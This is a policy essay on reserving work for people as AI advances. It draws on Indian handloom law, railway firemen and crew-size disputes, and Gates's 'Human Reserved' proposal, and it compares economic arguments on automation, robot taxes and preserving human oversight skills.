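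The study found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The study identifies AI only as a possible cause.

That caution is warranted because the size of the shortfall depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and it covers white-collar jobs at every level, not just junior ones. The same caution applies to figures on entry-level jobs. The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) reports that postings for these jobs in New York fell by about 37 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and cites automation and a preference for experienced staff. But interest rates also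 rose sharply in that period, and AI was much less capable than it is now.

Comparisons between occupations are more informative, because a general slowdown should affect many of them at once. Ide cites several studies in which junior workers fared relatively worse in occupations more exposed to AI. But those occupations could have had other problems, such as a correction after over-hiring in technology.

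### Barring AI from junior work

The complementarity-only rule would protect junior work if regulators adopted the strict reading, which would keep nearly all ordinary programming for people. The comparative reading would let firms automate the simplest tasks first, because AI is likely to overtake beginners before it overtakes experts. Those are the tasks that juniors do in return for their training.

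A ban on AI in junior tasks would restore the value of juniors' work. In the firm example, that work would again be worth $90,000, so hiring the junior would make sense. Ide's model also gives some support to a ban, because a ban could keep more novices working with the best experts. But customers would pay more for all simple work, including work that nobody learns from. And if high interest rates or earlier over-hiring caused most of the fall in recruitment, a ban would bring back few jobs.

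A ban looks too broad as a way to help people learn. It would stop novices from copying finished code, but also from asking an AI assistant why the code works. It would also be difficult to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

Changing how novices use AI is more promising. Employers could give them assistants that offer hints before solutions, and could have them explain the code they submit. Teaching can also help. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial in a university programming course in which brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Regular debugging tests without AI would show whether these measures were working, and would give novices a minimum amount of practice without AI.

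None of these changes would help someone who can't get a first job. If AI has made trainees unprofitable, someone has to cover the loss. In the example, a subsidy of $40,000 a year would let the firm break even on the junior while it kept using AI for other work. Unlike a ban, the subsidy could be limited to jobs that provide real training, although officials would need a way to identify them.

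## Work reserved for people: Indian handlooms, American railway crews and Gates's proposal

A ban on AI in junior jobs would follow earlier rules that kept work for people after machines could do it. India reserves certain textiles for hand weavers. American railway unions kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend, and American regulators now require at least two people on most freight trains. Bill Gates wants governments to set some jobs aside before AI takes them. Supporters of these rules mostly wanted to protect jobs or a valued kind of work, and only the railway rules were defended on safety grounds.

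### Hand weaving in India

India's *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* reserves certain textiles for handlooms, which weavers work by hand and foot, and bans weaving them on motor-driven power looms. It took effect on 31 March 1986. Both kinds of loom are machines, so the law divides the work by what drives the loom rather than by the limits of human ability.

The original list had 22 classes of article. An order the Government of India issued in September 2008 reserves 11, including saris, towels, bedsheets, rugs called durries, and wrapped garments such as dhotis and lungis. For each, it specifies the material and the range of products covered. The government needs this detail because power looms also make saris and bedsheets, and banning all power-loom versions would take cheap cloth away from many customers. But factory owners can use a precise definition to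 design products that fall just outside it. If the order reserved a cotton sari with a certain kind of border, a factory could change the border or add some polyester and legally sell a close substitute.

Illegal weaving is a separate problem. An inspector in a workshop can see what is on the loom, but may not be able to tell how finished cloth in a shop was made. Enforcement therefore depends on visiting a very large number of small workshops. Reliable figures on evasion are scarce, and a count of violations would partly reflect how often inspectors checked.

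The government can also let power looms make a reserved article solely for export or research. The export exemption makes sense because Indian law can't stop foreign customers from buying machine-made cloth elsewhere. The Act is still in force after forty years, and the Ministry of Textiles (2026) brought the latest amendments into effect on 16 June 2026.

Reserving cloth for handlooms protects weavers' jobs, but it could still reduce employment elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from a separate Indian policy that reserved products for small manufacturers. *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) examines what happened when the government ended that policy. The government lifted the restriction on different products at different times, so the study could compare factories affected early with those affected later. It also compared districts by how much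 of their industry the policy had covered. Employment and wages grew faster in districts where more industry lost its protection. Firms that entered the newly opened markets expanded, as did those held back by the size limits, while many of the small producers shrank.

That policy limited the size of firms but not their choice of machines, so the result applies only partly to weaving. A large factory that replaces several small ones may still need many workers, but a power loom needs far fewer weavers to make the same amount of cloth. If one power-loom weaver replaced eight hand weavers, sales would have to grow eightfold to keep as many weavers employed. Ending the handloom reservation could therefore eliminate jobs, even though ending the other policy seems to have created them.

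### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire and boiler while the engineer drove. When American railways began using diesels in the early 1930s, they ran them with only an engineer. Horowitz recounts in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* that the firemen's union threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad in 1935, and the railroad agreed to put a fireman on its streamlined passenger diesels. A national agreement extended the requirement to most diesels in 1937. The union wrote in its journal that it expected this to create about 700 jobs on locomotives that one man was already running.

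Railways tried to reverse the agreement in the 1950s, and the union defended the job mainly on safety grounds. After a strike at the Canadian Pacific Railway in January 1957, a royal commission led by R. L. Kellock examined whether freight and yard locomotives needed firemen. (Yard locomotives move cars around to assemble trains.) A freight train then usually had a crew of five, with the engineer, the fireman and a trainman in the locomotive and two others at the back of the train. The union made four main claims:

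| Why the union said firemen were needed | The commission's answer |
|---|---|
| To pass on hand signals given on the left side of the locomotive | Ground crews could signal the engineer directly. Where the track layout prevented this, the railway could use radio or a second set of controls. |
| To look out for people, vehicles and signals | On freight trains, the trainman already sat on the left. Passenger locomotives managed with two people in the cab. |
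| To help with mechanical problems | The railway no longer expected crews to do most repairs. An engineer might have to stop the train to reset an alarm, but not often. |
| To take over from a sick or tired engineer | The trainman could stop the train with an emergency valve. Some locomotives also had a dead-man control, which stops the train if the engineer becomes incapacitated. |

The commission could also point to railways that already worked without firemen, such as the Quebec North Shore & Labrador Railway, which ran 357 miles to an iron-mining area. Lighter diesels often had no fireman either, because the union's agreements covered only locomotives above a certain weight. The commission found no evidence that the weight limit was related to safety.

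It concluded that the job was unnecessary and accepted the railway's plan for the roughly 2,475 firemen affected. Firemen hired before April 1953 kept their rights, and the railway would leave their posts empty when they retired or moved on. Those hired in the next three years would get other train or yard work where it was available. More recent recruits would get only preference over outside applicants. The union went on strike again in May 1958, but other railway unions gave it little support, and it accepted the plan after three days.

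The American dispute lasted longer. Congress ordered compulsory arbitration on 28 August 1963 to prevent a national rail strike, according to a court opinion published by vLex, and Arbitration Board 282 issued its award that November. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that the award would eliminate 90 per cent of the firemen's jobs and that both union members of the board had dissented. The union could choose which 10 per cent of freight and yard crews kept a fireman, on grounds of safety or excessive workload.

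Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), which the president appointed when the dispute resumed, quoted the arbitrators' reasoning. The arbitrators rejected the popular charge that firemen did no useful work, but found that freight trains didn't usually need one because the head brakeman also rode in the cab. For yard engines, they relied partly on dead-man controls. Each engine had to have one before it could run without a fireman, as the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) explains. One railway ordered the controls in early 1965 but didn't finish installing them until December 1966, about nine months after the award expired.

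The Canadian commission and the American arbitrators both relied on a second person being in the cab of a freight train, so their reasoning supported removing the third person but not leaving the engineer alone.

### Accidents after the 1963 award

The award eliminated about 18,000 jobs. In 1965 the union asked for many of them to be restored, and in 1970 it gave the emergency board statistical evidence that having fewer firemen had raised accident rates. The railways replied that the changes in the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. The board found the union's evidence too weak to justify restoring the jobs. It noted that the neutral members of every earlier board had found firemen unnecessary on freight and yard diesels, except in rare conditions.

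The board's decision doesn't prove that removing the firemen was harmless. Railways introduced other new technology after 1963, which could also have changed accident rates. Comparing crews that kept a fireman with crews that lost one would not show the effect reliably either, because the union could keep firemen on the runs it considered most dangerous or demanding. Those runs might have had more accidents even if the firemen were preventing some.

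The cost of restoring the jobs was easier to estimate, and the railways put it at $233 million for 1969, or about $13,000 per job. Together with the $179 million they already spent on firemen, that would have equaled about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income. The railways had an interest in a high figure, but even half their estimate would have required a substantial safety benefit to justify it.

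The board recommended combining the fireman's job with the brakeman's, hiring no new firemen and letting the existing ones leave gradually. It also asked the union to stop opposing the repeal of state laws that set minimum crews.

### The two-person crew rule

Train crews kept shrinking, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. Some smaller railways now run trains with only one person.

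In 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had also tried to block state rules on crew size.

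The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two people the default crew. Smaller railways that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo. Smaller railways may also start new one-person services without hazardous cargo if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. One of these is an alerter, which sounds an alarm when the engineer is inactive and brakes the train if there is no response. The largest railways need approval and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

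That last requirement resembles EASA's test for letting one airline pilot fly alone, and both are less strict than the complementarity-only rule. The exceptions for smaller railways are harder to justify on safety alone, since an established one-person service can still carry dangerous cargo. Older American crew laws had similar exceptions. Arkansas passed laws in 1907 and 1913 to improve railway safety but set mileage limits that exempted railways operating only within the state, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago R. I. & Pac. R. Co.* (1968) describes.

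The 2024 rule has been in effect since June of that year. Several railways and two trade associations challenged it in court, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reported that the associations were considering what to do next.

### Evidence for a second crew member

The FRA argued that trains had become longer and harder to manage, with some now nearly three miles long. It also cited a rise of more than 40 per cent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. But Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in her dissent that the FRA had not connected those accidents to crew size. Most trains had at least two people on board throughout that period, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of cutting crews from two to one. It does suggest that having two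 people on board often fails to prevent human error.

The Lac-Mégantic disaster is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to it. The FRA also cited a 2013 accident at Casselton, North Dakota, where an oil train hit a derailed grain train and crew members helped keep the fire from getting out of control. The Casselton accident is better evidence for larger crews, though in 2019 the FRA had argued that one person with a good emergency plan could have managed the same response.

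Much of the remaining evidence came from research on how crews work together and from public comments. One former engineer described a child on the track who didn't react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Others described conductors opening blocked road crossings so that ambulances could pass. These accounts show how a second person can help, but not how often that happens or how many accidents two people cause by distracting each other.

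Better statistics would take a long time to collect. Suppose a group of trains would have two serious accidents a year with two-person crews and three with one-person crews. Regulators would need about 18 years of data on the one-person trains to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. This supports the court's view that the FRA didn't have to wait for more accidents before acting. But an unnecessary second person could stay on board for just as long before anyone could show that one was enough. Railways that get special approval for one-person trains have to report safety data every year, which should slowly improve the evidence.

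The FRA's most relevant point for oversight concerns Positive Train Control, which can automatically stop a train to prevent some collisions and derailments. The system has outages and malfunctions, and the FRA identified eight of the conductor's safety functions that it doesn't perform. A second person is therefore useful partly as a backup for automation. The conductor can provide this backup without doing the system's job by hand every day, so the argument supports having enough people on board but doesn't require banning train control.

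The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate was low partly because the FRA assumed that the rule wouldn't add to labour costs at the largest railways, which already used two people on their main lines. Branch objected that the estimate left out labour costs that the rule would impose. The FRA's 2016 estimate, which counted the cost of delaying or preventing new one-person services, had been as high as $27.7 million. If automation makes one-person trains practical on the largest railways, the savings those railways give up could be much greater than either figure.

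### Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs

Gates made his proposal in August 2026 in an essay called "The turbulent AI era is here", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Human reserved*. He compares reserved jobs to nature reserves, which people could build on but choose to leave alone. He expects machines to become fully capable of the reserved work, so the proposal would bar them from it even where they were at least as safe as people.

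Gates suggests permanently reserving some jobs for people, such as childcare, jury service and the kind of care his father received while living with Alzheimer's disease. In another example from the essay, quoted by GeekWire, he sees no technical obstacle to a robot telling a patient that they have an incurable disease, but thinks it shouldn't happen.

Gates would temporarily protect other jobs because the people in them are unlikely to find new work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). His examples include factory workers near the end of their careers and a construction worker in his fifties. In teaching and health care, he would let people use AI while protecting the profession. He also proposes taxing AI and robots, partly to reduce the incentive to replace workers.

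Gates told Axios that an extreme version might initially reserve 40 per cent of jobs, and that he couldn't get the figure any higher. He reached it by working through options with the chatbot Claude, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement. These would share the reserved work among more people without adding to it. If reserved work filled 30 of every 100 full-time jobs at eight hours a day, cutting the day to six hours would turn those 30 jobs into 40. Reserving 40 per cent of jobs could therefore mean keeping AI out of much less than 40 per cent of today's work.

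Gates acknowledges that he hasn't settled who would choose the jobs or by what criteria. The railway dispute shows why this matters, since the firemen's union had an obvious interest in finding safety reasons to keep its members employed, and the railways had an obvious interest in dismissing them. Neutral boards were useful because they could examine each claimed duty separately. A claim that work is "deeply personal" would be harder to test. Some patients might prefer to hear bad news from a machine in private, and no accident rate could settle whether they should have that choice.

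Temporary protection also needs a credible end date. Protected workers have good reason to ask for an extension, and each new recruit adds to the number who would lose if protection ended. The Canadian Pacific plan avoided much of this problem by giving full protection only to people hired before a certain date and eliminating their posts when they left. Gates's protection for older workers could work the same way, with employers free to automate each job once the person in it retired.

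Companies could cheat by keeping a person in a reserved job while a machine did most of the work. This would be harder to detect than a missing crew member, because an inspector can count the people on a train but can't easily tell how much of a document is a machine's work.

Foreign competition, which Axios also raises as an objection, would affect some reserved jobs much more than others. Parents can't easily import childcare, and foreign companies can't take over jury service. But if one country reserved factory jobs and another automated them, customers could buy the cheaper imports, and the protected workers might lose their jobs anyway. India's export exemption for power looms deals with sales abroad, but a government might also need to restrict imports to protect factory workers at home, which would raise prices further for customers.

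Canadian HR Reporter found that no government had adopted the proposal, so there is no direct evidence of how it would work.

### Skills that people needed later

India's reservation may help keep hand weaving alive, but hand weavers are not a backup for power looms. They don't check the factories' cloth, and they could replace at most a small part of the factories' output if the power looms stopped. People value the handwoven cloth, and weavers depend on their skill for a living. Those can be good reasons to protect the skill, but they don't support a claim about safety.

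The fireman's original skill of tending a boiler had little use on a diesel, but the job also trained people to become engineers. In 1970, the union argued that railways promoted engineers from among the firemen, and it presented figures on a shortage of engineers after the award removed most firemen. If the union was right, the railways had cut a routine job without realising how much they relied on it to train people for a more skilled one. Software firms may face the same problem if AI takes over the work of junior programmers.

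The emergency board still didn't recommend bringing the firemen back. It proposed that the railways and the union develop a programme to train employees for promotion to engineer or conductor. This could supply new engineers without the railways paying thousands of extra people to ride in locomotives. But training also costs money, and a railway could cut a training programme more easily than a job protected by a union agreement.

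The two-person crew rule keeps a conductor on board who can help in an emergency by setting hand brakes, separating cars and noticing the engineer's mistakes. But the conductor doesn't drive, so the rule gives nobody extra practice at driving. In this respect, the conductor is a weaker backup than a second airline pilot, who can take over the controls.

Gates's permanent reservations could preserve skills such as caring for the elderly, because new people would keep entering the work and learning from those already in it. The temporary ones would preserve a skill only until the last protected worker retires, because nobody has a reason to train a successor if an employer may automate a job when its holder retires.

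## Economic arguments over complementing and replacing workers

Reserving a job for people protects those who hold it, but economists disagree about whether machines that replace workers harm workers as a whole. Some would like AI to concentrate on things people can't do, which sounds like the complementarity-only rule, but the best-known advocates of this view don't propose a ban.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

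Economists often analyse automation by treating production as a set of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who described this approach in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019, separate three effects of new technology. Automation displaces workers from tasks they used to do. It also raises productivity, which can lower prices and increase demand for the tasks people still do. Other technologies create new tasks in which people have an advantage, which brings workers back into production.

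Workers' total pay depends on the value of what an industry sells and on labour's share of that value. Automation always reduces the share, so total pay falls unless sales grow enough to make up for it. Suppose that making a table takes ten tasks, each of which costs $10 in wages, and that a furniture maker sells tables at cost. Machines then take over five of the tasks. If customers respond strongly to price, so that halving it would quadruple sales, the result depends on how good the machines are:

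| Machine's cost per task | Price of a table | Tables sold | Workers' total pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No machines | $100.00 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| $9.50 | $97.50 | 1,052 | $52,600 |
| $1.00 | $55.00 | 3,306 | $165,300 |

The $9.50 machine is barely cheaper than a worker. It replaces workers in half their tasks but hardly lowers the price of tables, so total pay nearly halves. Economists often call this so-so automation. The $1 machine replaces workers in the same tasks, but it makes tables so cheap that workers earn more in total from the five tasks they keep. But if customers spent the same total on tables whatever the price, pay would fall to about $91,000.

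Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American employment grew more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks and productivity grew more slowly. New tasks have been very important over longer periods. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

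In this model, the strict reading of the complementarity-only rule prevents displacement because it bars machines from any task a person could do. But it excludes the $1 machine as well as the $9.50 one. The comparative reading allows a machine as soon as it is slightly better than the workers, when the productivity gain is least likely to make up for the lost tasks.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that this goal has led researchers to focus too much on imitating people. Machines that imitate workers can replace them, and workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power. Society could in principle share the wealth from full automation, but people whose work nobody needed would be trapped, because they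 would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines and have no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson also argues that automation can change who owns knowledge. An employer can't take a worker's expertise away or sell it to someone else, so the worker can demand a share of what it produces. Once a company has put the same expertise into software, the company can own, copy and sell it. Brynjolfsson worries about economic and political power, but the same change could weaken oversight, because outsiders would find it harder to check a machine if only its owner still had the relevant expertise.

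He also thinks that machines that imitate human workers produce less value than machines that do what people can't. If ancient Greek engineers had automated every job of their time, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

Brynjolfsson therefore wants new benchmarks for AI systems that "exceed anything that could be done by humans alone". This is close to the strict reading, except that he offers it as a goal for researchers and doesn't want to slow technology. He doubts that any official could decide in advance which inventions will help workers and which will replace them, since most can do both. A hospital could use the same diagnostic software to double-check its radiologists or to employ fewer of them. He prefers broad financial incentives, which don't require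 officials to classify each machine.

### Automation tools and collaboration tools

*A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) draws a distinction that is more useful for safety, between automation tools and collaboration tools. An automation tool, such as a car's automatic transmission, works without any expertise from the user. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, is useful only to someone who has the relevant expertise. An automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a collaboration tool can be helpful even if it sometimes fails.

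A tool causes problems when it automates most of a job but still needs an expert to take over in an emergency. Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The pilots, who had little recent practice flying by hand, suddenly had to do so amid at least 19 warning and caution messages. They put a working aircraft into a stall from which they could have recovered.

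Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that combines readings from several instruments into one picture of where the aircraft is going. The pilot keeps flying throughout, so they don't have to take over suddenly if the screen fails. Autor and Manyika say airlines have found that landings with these displays cause fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landings, but they give no figures.

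Read strictly, the policy would ban the head-up display, because pilots can read the separate instruments and combine the information themselves. Because the display keeps pilots in practice, banning it would work against the policy's aim of preserving their skills.

Designing good collaboration tools is hard. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, radiologists worked with an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them, but on average they did no better with it. They often overruled the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. In another set of trials on 2,133 difficult medical cases, doctors who reviewed AI suggestions did better than either doctors or AI alone. Autor and Manyika accept that automation is sometimes better, and that people may eventually stop driving altogether. Their argument for collaboration applies where a person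 still has to be the fail-safe, so it weakens as machines become reliable enough not to need one.

### Proposals to steer AI towards workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types:

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
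|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Makes existing machines better | Faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do expert tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for established experts | Could rise or fall |

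They count only the technologies that create new tasks as clearly good for workers. The complementarity-only rule instead allows automation only of tasks that people can't already do. Under a strict reading, a hospital couldn't use a tool that lets nurses do a doctor's task, because doctors can already do it.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference between complementing and replacing workers with imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One tells an untrained worker exactly what to do. Another helps a qualified mechanic diagnose faults and generates realistic cases to practise on. Both might keep aircraft flying, but a hangar using the first may have nobody who can recognise a bad instruction. The strict reading of the policy bans both from diagnosing faults that mechanics can find themselves.

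Firms may choose too much automation because it weakens workers' bargaining position. Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year, earns $80,000 and could produce $50,000 in another job. A machine that costs $60,000 a year would produce $90,000. Replacing the worker raises the firm's profit by $10,000, from $20,000 to $30,000. But the economy loses $20,000, because the worker adds $50,000 more at this firm than in the other job, while the machine adds only $30,000 after its cost.

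Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy, none of which bans automation. They would use public spending on health care and education to favour tools that support staff. Public insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health care, so this spending gives the government real influence. They would also build up the government's own expertise in AI, fund research on collaboration, run prize competitions and tax labour and automation more evenly. Their other proposals are stronger competition policy, a greater say for workers, legal protection against companies that train AI on people's expertise without paying them, and looser occupational licensing. Loosening licensing is the opposite of reserving work, because it would let more people use AI to enter protected occupations.

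### When replacing one worker helps another

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply to Brynjolfsson that the same machine can replace one person's skill and make another person's more useful. In their model, a job consists of a task that needs a rare skill and a task that anyone can do. Before AI, firms hire only specialists and have them do both tasks, because dividing the job between two people wastes too much effort. If AI takes over the rare task, everyone else can do the job.

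Suppose there are two ordinary workers for every specialist. The specialist produces $100,000 a year, and the ordinary workers each earn $40,000 in other jobs. With AI doing the specialist task, each of the three can produce $120,000, and the AI costs $36,000 per worker. If firms reorganise the job around the AI and competition passes the gains to workers, each earns $84,000. The specialist loses up to $16,000, the others gain $44,000 each, and total pay rises from at most $180,000 to $252,000. If all three had been specialists, the same AI could have lowered everyone's pay, as in Brynjolfsson's trap. If the AI's owner charged $80,000 per worker, the ordinary workers would gain nothing.

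Taxi driving shows both effects. London's drivers typically study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, but digital maps now let almost anyone find the way. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. Relative to average earnings, the occupation's total pay more than doubled. Maps only partly explain these changes, because ride-hailing apps also made it much easier to start work as a driver.

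The same change weakens oversight, because drivers who have always used maps may never learn the streets and so are less able to notice a bad route. A technology can widen opportunity for workers while also causing never-skilling. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of failure, which are usually minor for a taxi passenger but could be fatal for a patient whose nurse relied on an AI diagnosis.

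Agrawal and colleagues also argue that machines with abilities people lack can increase inequality. Computers and the internet mostly did things that people couldn't, yet they helped highly educated workers more than others and displaced many clerks and bookkeepers. Companies can redesign a workplace around a new capability and then need fewer staff. Even the strict reading of the policy would therefore not reliably protect jobs.

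*WTF is pro worker AI*, by Gans, extends the criticism to the 2026 proposals. Expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads expertise also makes it less valuable. Schools have the same effect. They reduced the premium people once earned for being able to read, but nobody considers universal literacy bad for workers. Gans also thinks a technology's effects are too hard to predict for governments to promote the "pro-worker" kind. He would begin by identifying a cost that the market leaves out, as economists did with pollution.

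### Why ability is the wrong test

All three readings of the rule compare what people and machines can do, but an efficient division of work depends on what each would have to give up to do a given task.

Suppose a person can make 4 units of X or 2 units of Y in an hour, and a machine can make 40 units of X or 10 of Y. The machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to make one Y, the machine could have made 4 X, while the person could have made only 2. The person gives up less, and so has what economists call a comparative advantage in Y. If customers need 2 units of Y, an hour's work by each can produce:

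| Who does the work | X | Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine makes X, person makes Y | 40 | 2 |
| Machine makes Y and then X, person makes X | 36 | 2 |
| Machine makes both, person does nothing | 32 | 2 |
| Person makes Y, machine does nothing | 0 | 2 |

The strict reading leads to the last row, because a person can make both products. The comparative reading allows the machine to make both. A firm could still choose the first row, but a manager who gave each task to whichever did it better would choose the third, leaving the person with no work.

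Under the performance reading, the division of work depends on deadlines. The machine takes 90 seconds to make one X and the person takes 15 minutes. If customers need each X within five minutes but can wait an hour for Y, the rule assigns X to the machine and Y to the person, which happens to be the best division. If instead Y is urgent and X can wait, the rule bars the machine from making X, where it is most useful.

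The rule can also go wrong when the machine is worse than the person at both tasks, for example if it makes only 2 X or half a Y in an hour. It should still make X while the person makes Y. Under all three readings, it would stay switched off, and customers would lose 2 units of X an hour.

These results assume that machine time is scarce. If a firm can rent unlimited machine time at $100 an hour, it can get 2 units of Y for $20, so it will pay a person who makes 2 units an hour no more than $20 an hour. If the rental price falls to $10, the most it will pay is $2. Comparative advantage can leave people with useful work even when machines are better at everything, but it doesn't ensure that the work pays enough to live on.

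Other limits to automation come from people's preferences and moral views rather than from productivity. Chess fans still watch human players whom computers can easily beat, and many people think that only a human judge should sentence an offender. These limits could also weaken. Customers' tastes may change as machines improve, and people who want human judges because they make better decisions would have to reconsider if machines did better, though people who think a human should decide regardless of the result would not.

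The comparative advantage argument also leaves out oversight. A person who makes only Y gets no practice at X, and may be unable to check the machine's work or take over from it. Occasional practice would reduce output only slightly in this example. If the person spent one hour in every 20 making X, and the machine made up the missing Y, the pair would produce 796 units of X over 20 hours instead of 800. Under the strict reading, all 800 would be lost if customers still needed the same amount of Y.

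### Taxes and subsidies compared with a ban

A tax on machines discourages automation without forbidding it. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derive formulas for the best tax when a technology creates winners and losers and the government can't compensate each person exactly. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that the best tax on robots, given existing American income taxes, was between 1 and 3.7 per cent of their value. Costinot and Werning also found that the tax may need to fall as automation spreads, even as inequality increases.

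A small tax has its greatest effect on machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers. In the furniture example, a 3.7 per cent tax would raise the cost of the $9.70 machine to $10.06 per task, slightly more than a worker. The $1 machine would cost less than $1.04 and still be far cheaper than a worker. The tax would also fail to stop some so-so automation, since the $9.50 machine would cost only $9.85. A ban works like an infinite tax, so it would stop all three machines.

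Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, derive a different schedule from workers' ability to change careers. In their model, people choose their skills when young, and older workers in routine jobs can no longer move to other work. The best policy is to tax robots until those workers retire. Gates's temporary reservations follow similar timing, but a tax would let firms adopt the most productive machines sooner. The model does not support protecting routine work permanently, because future workers can train for other jobs.

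Both studies are about income and leave out oversight capacity. A country that needed people who could take over from machines might want a higher tax, or one that continued after today's workers retired. But a tax on machines would be an imprecise way to preserve skill, because a hospital that let every radiologist fall out of practice would pay just as much as one that trained its staff well.

Some current tax rules favor replacing workers. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The company without employees generates much less tax because it pays no wages. In 2021, the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on earnings from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Taxing work and capital more equally would remove an artificial reason to replace people, while leaving firms free to use machines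 that are worth their cost.

A subsidy for training or practice would target oversight better than either kind of tax, because it would pay directly for the skill that oversight requires. Officials would still have to check that the practice was real and covered the faults people might need to catch.

### Whether firms impose the cost of lost oversight on others

Oversight capacity is a plausible answer to Gans's question about what the market fails to price. If a factory's only loss from a failed machine is its own output, its owners have good reason to keep staff who can step in. But when a failure injures patients or passengers and the firm doesn't fully compensate them, others bear part of the cost, so the firm has less reason to keep such staff.

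Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a year on regular practice to preserve a skill, and this prevents $150,000 in expected harm. If the hospital would bear only $60,000 of that harm, it saves a net $40,000 by cancelling the practice, while patients and others lose $90,000. A subsidy of slightly more than $40,000, liability for all the harm, or a minimum practice requirement would each lead it to keep the practice. Banning the software to preserve the same skill would be far more expensive if the software provided $2 million a year in better care.

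Workers trained to check AI, like trained junior staff, may take their skills to a competitor. A firm may hope to hire experienced checkers from elsewhere instead of training its own, but if every firm does this, there may eventually be few to hire.

The shortage would be worst if many firms used the same AI system. Ten hospitals could each plan to borrow two radiologists from the others during an outage. That would work if one hospital's software failed, but if a shared system failed everywhere, all ten would need extra staff and none could lend any. Each hospital's decision to keep fewer skilled people would then make the others less safe.

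These costs will vary widely between industries, and the models of robot taxes don't estimate them. The costs justify action where failures harm outsiders and human skill would reduce the harm, but they don't justify protecting every task a person can do.

### Lobel's duty to automate

Lobel proposes nearly the opposite of the complementarity-only rule. Where AI performs better than people, she wants the public to have a right to demand it and organisations to have a duty to use it. In some cases she would prohibit people from intervening. She argues that lawmakers hold AI to a double standard because they list its risks without asking how often people fail at the same task.

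In her comparison, lawmakers would consider accuracy, but they would also ask whether people or machines can serve more of the public, explain their decisions better, leave clearer evidence of mistakes, improve faster and fit better into liability law. This test is more demanding than the comparative reading, since a machine could be more accurate than people but make errors that nobody can trace. It still omits how well people would cope without the machine after years of relying on it.

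Driving is one of Lobel's main examples. A California bill in 2023 would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Supporters presented it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes and would deal with lost jobs separately, through retraining, taxation and social welfare.

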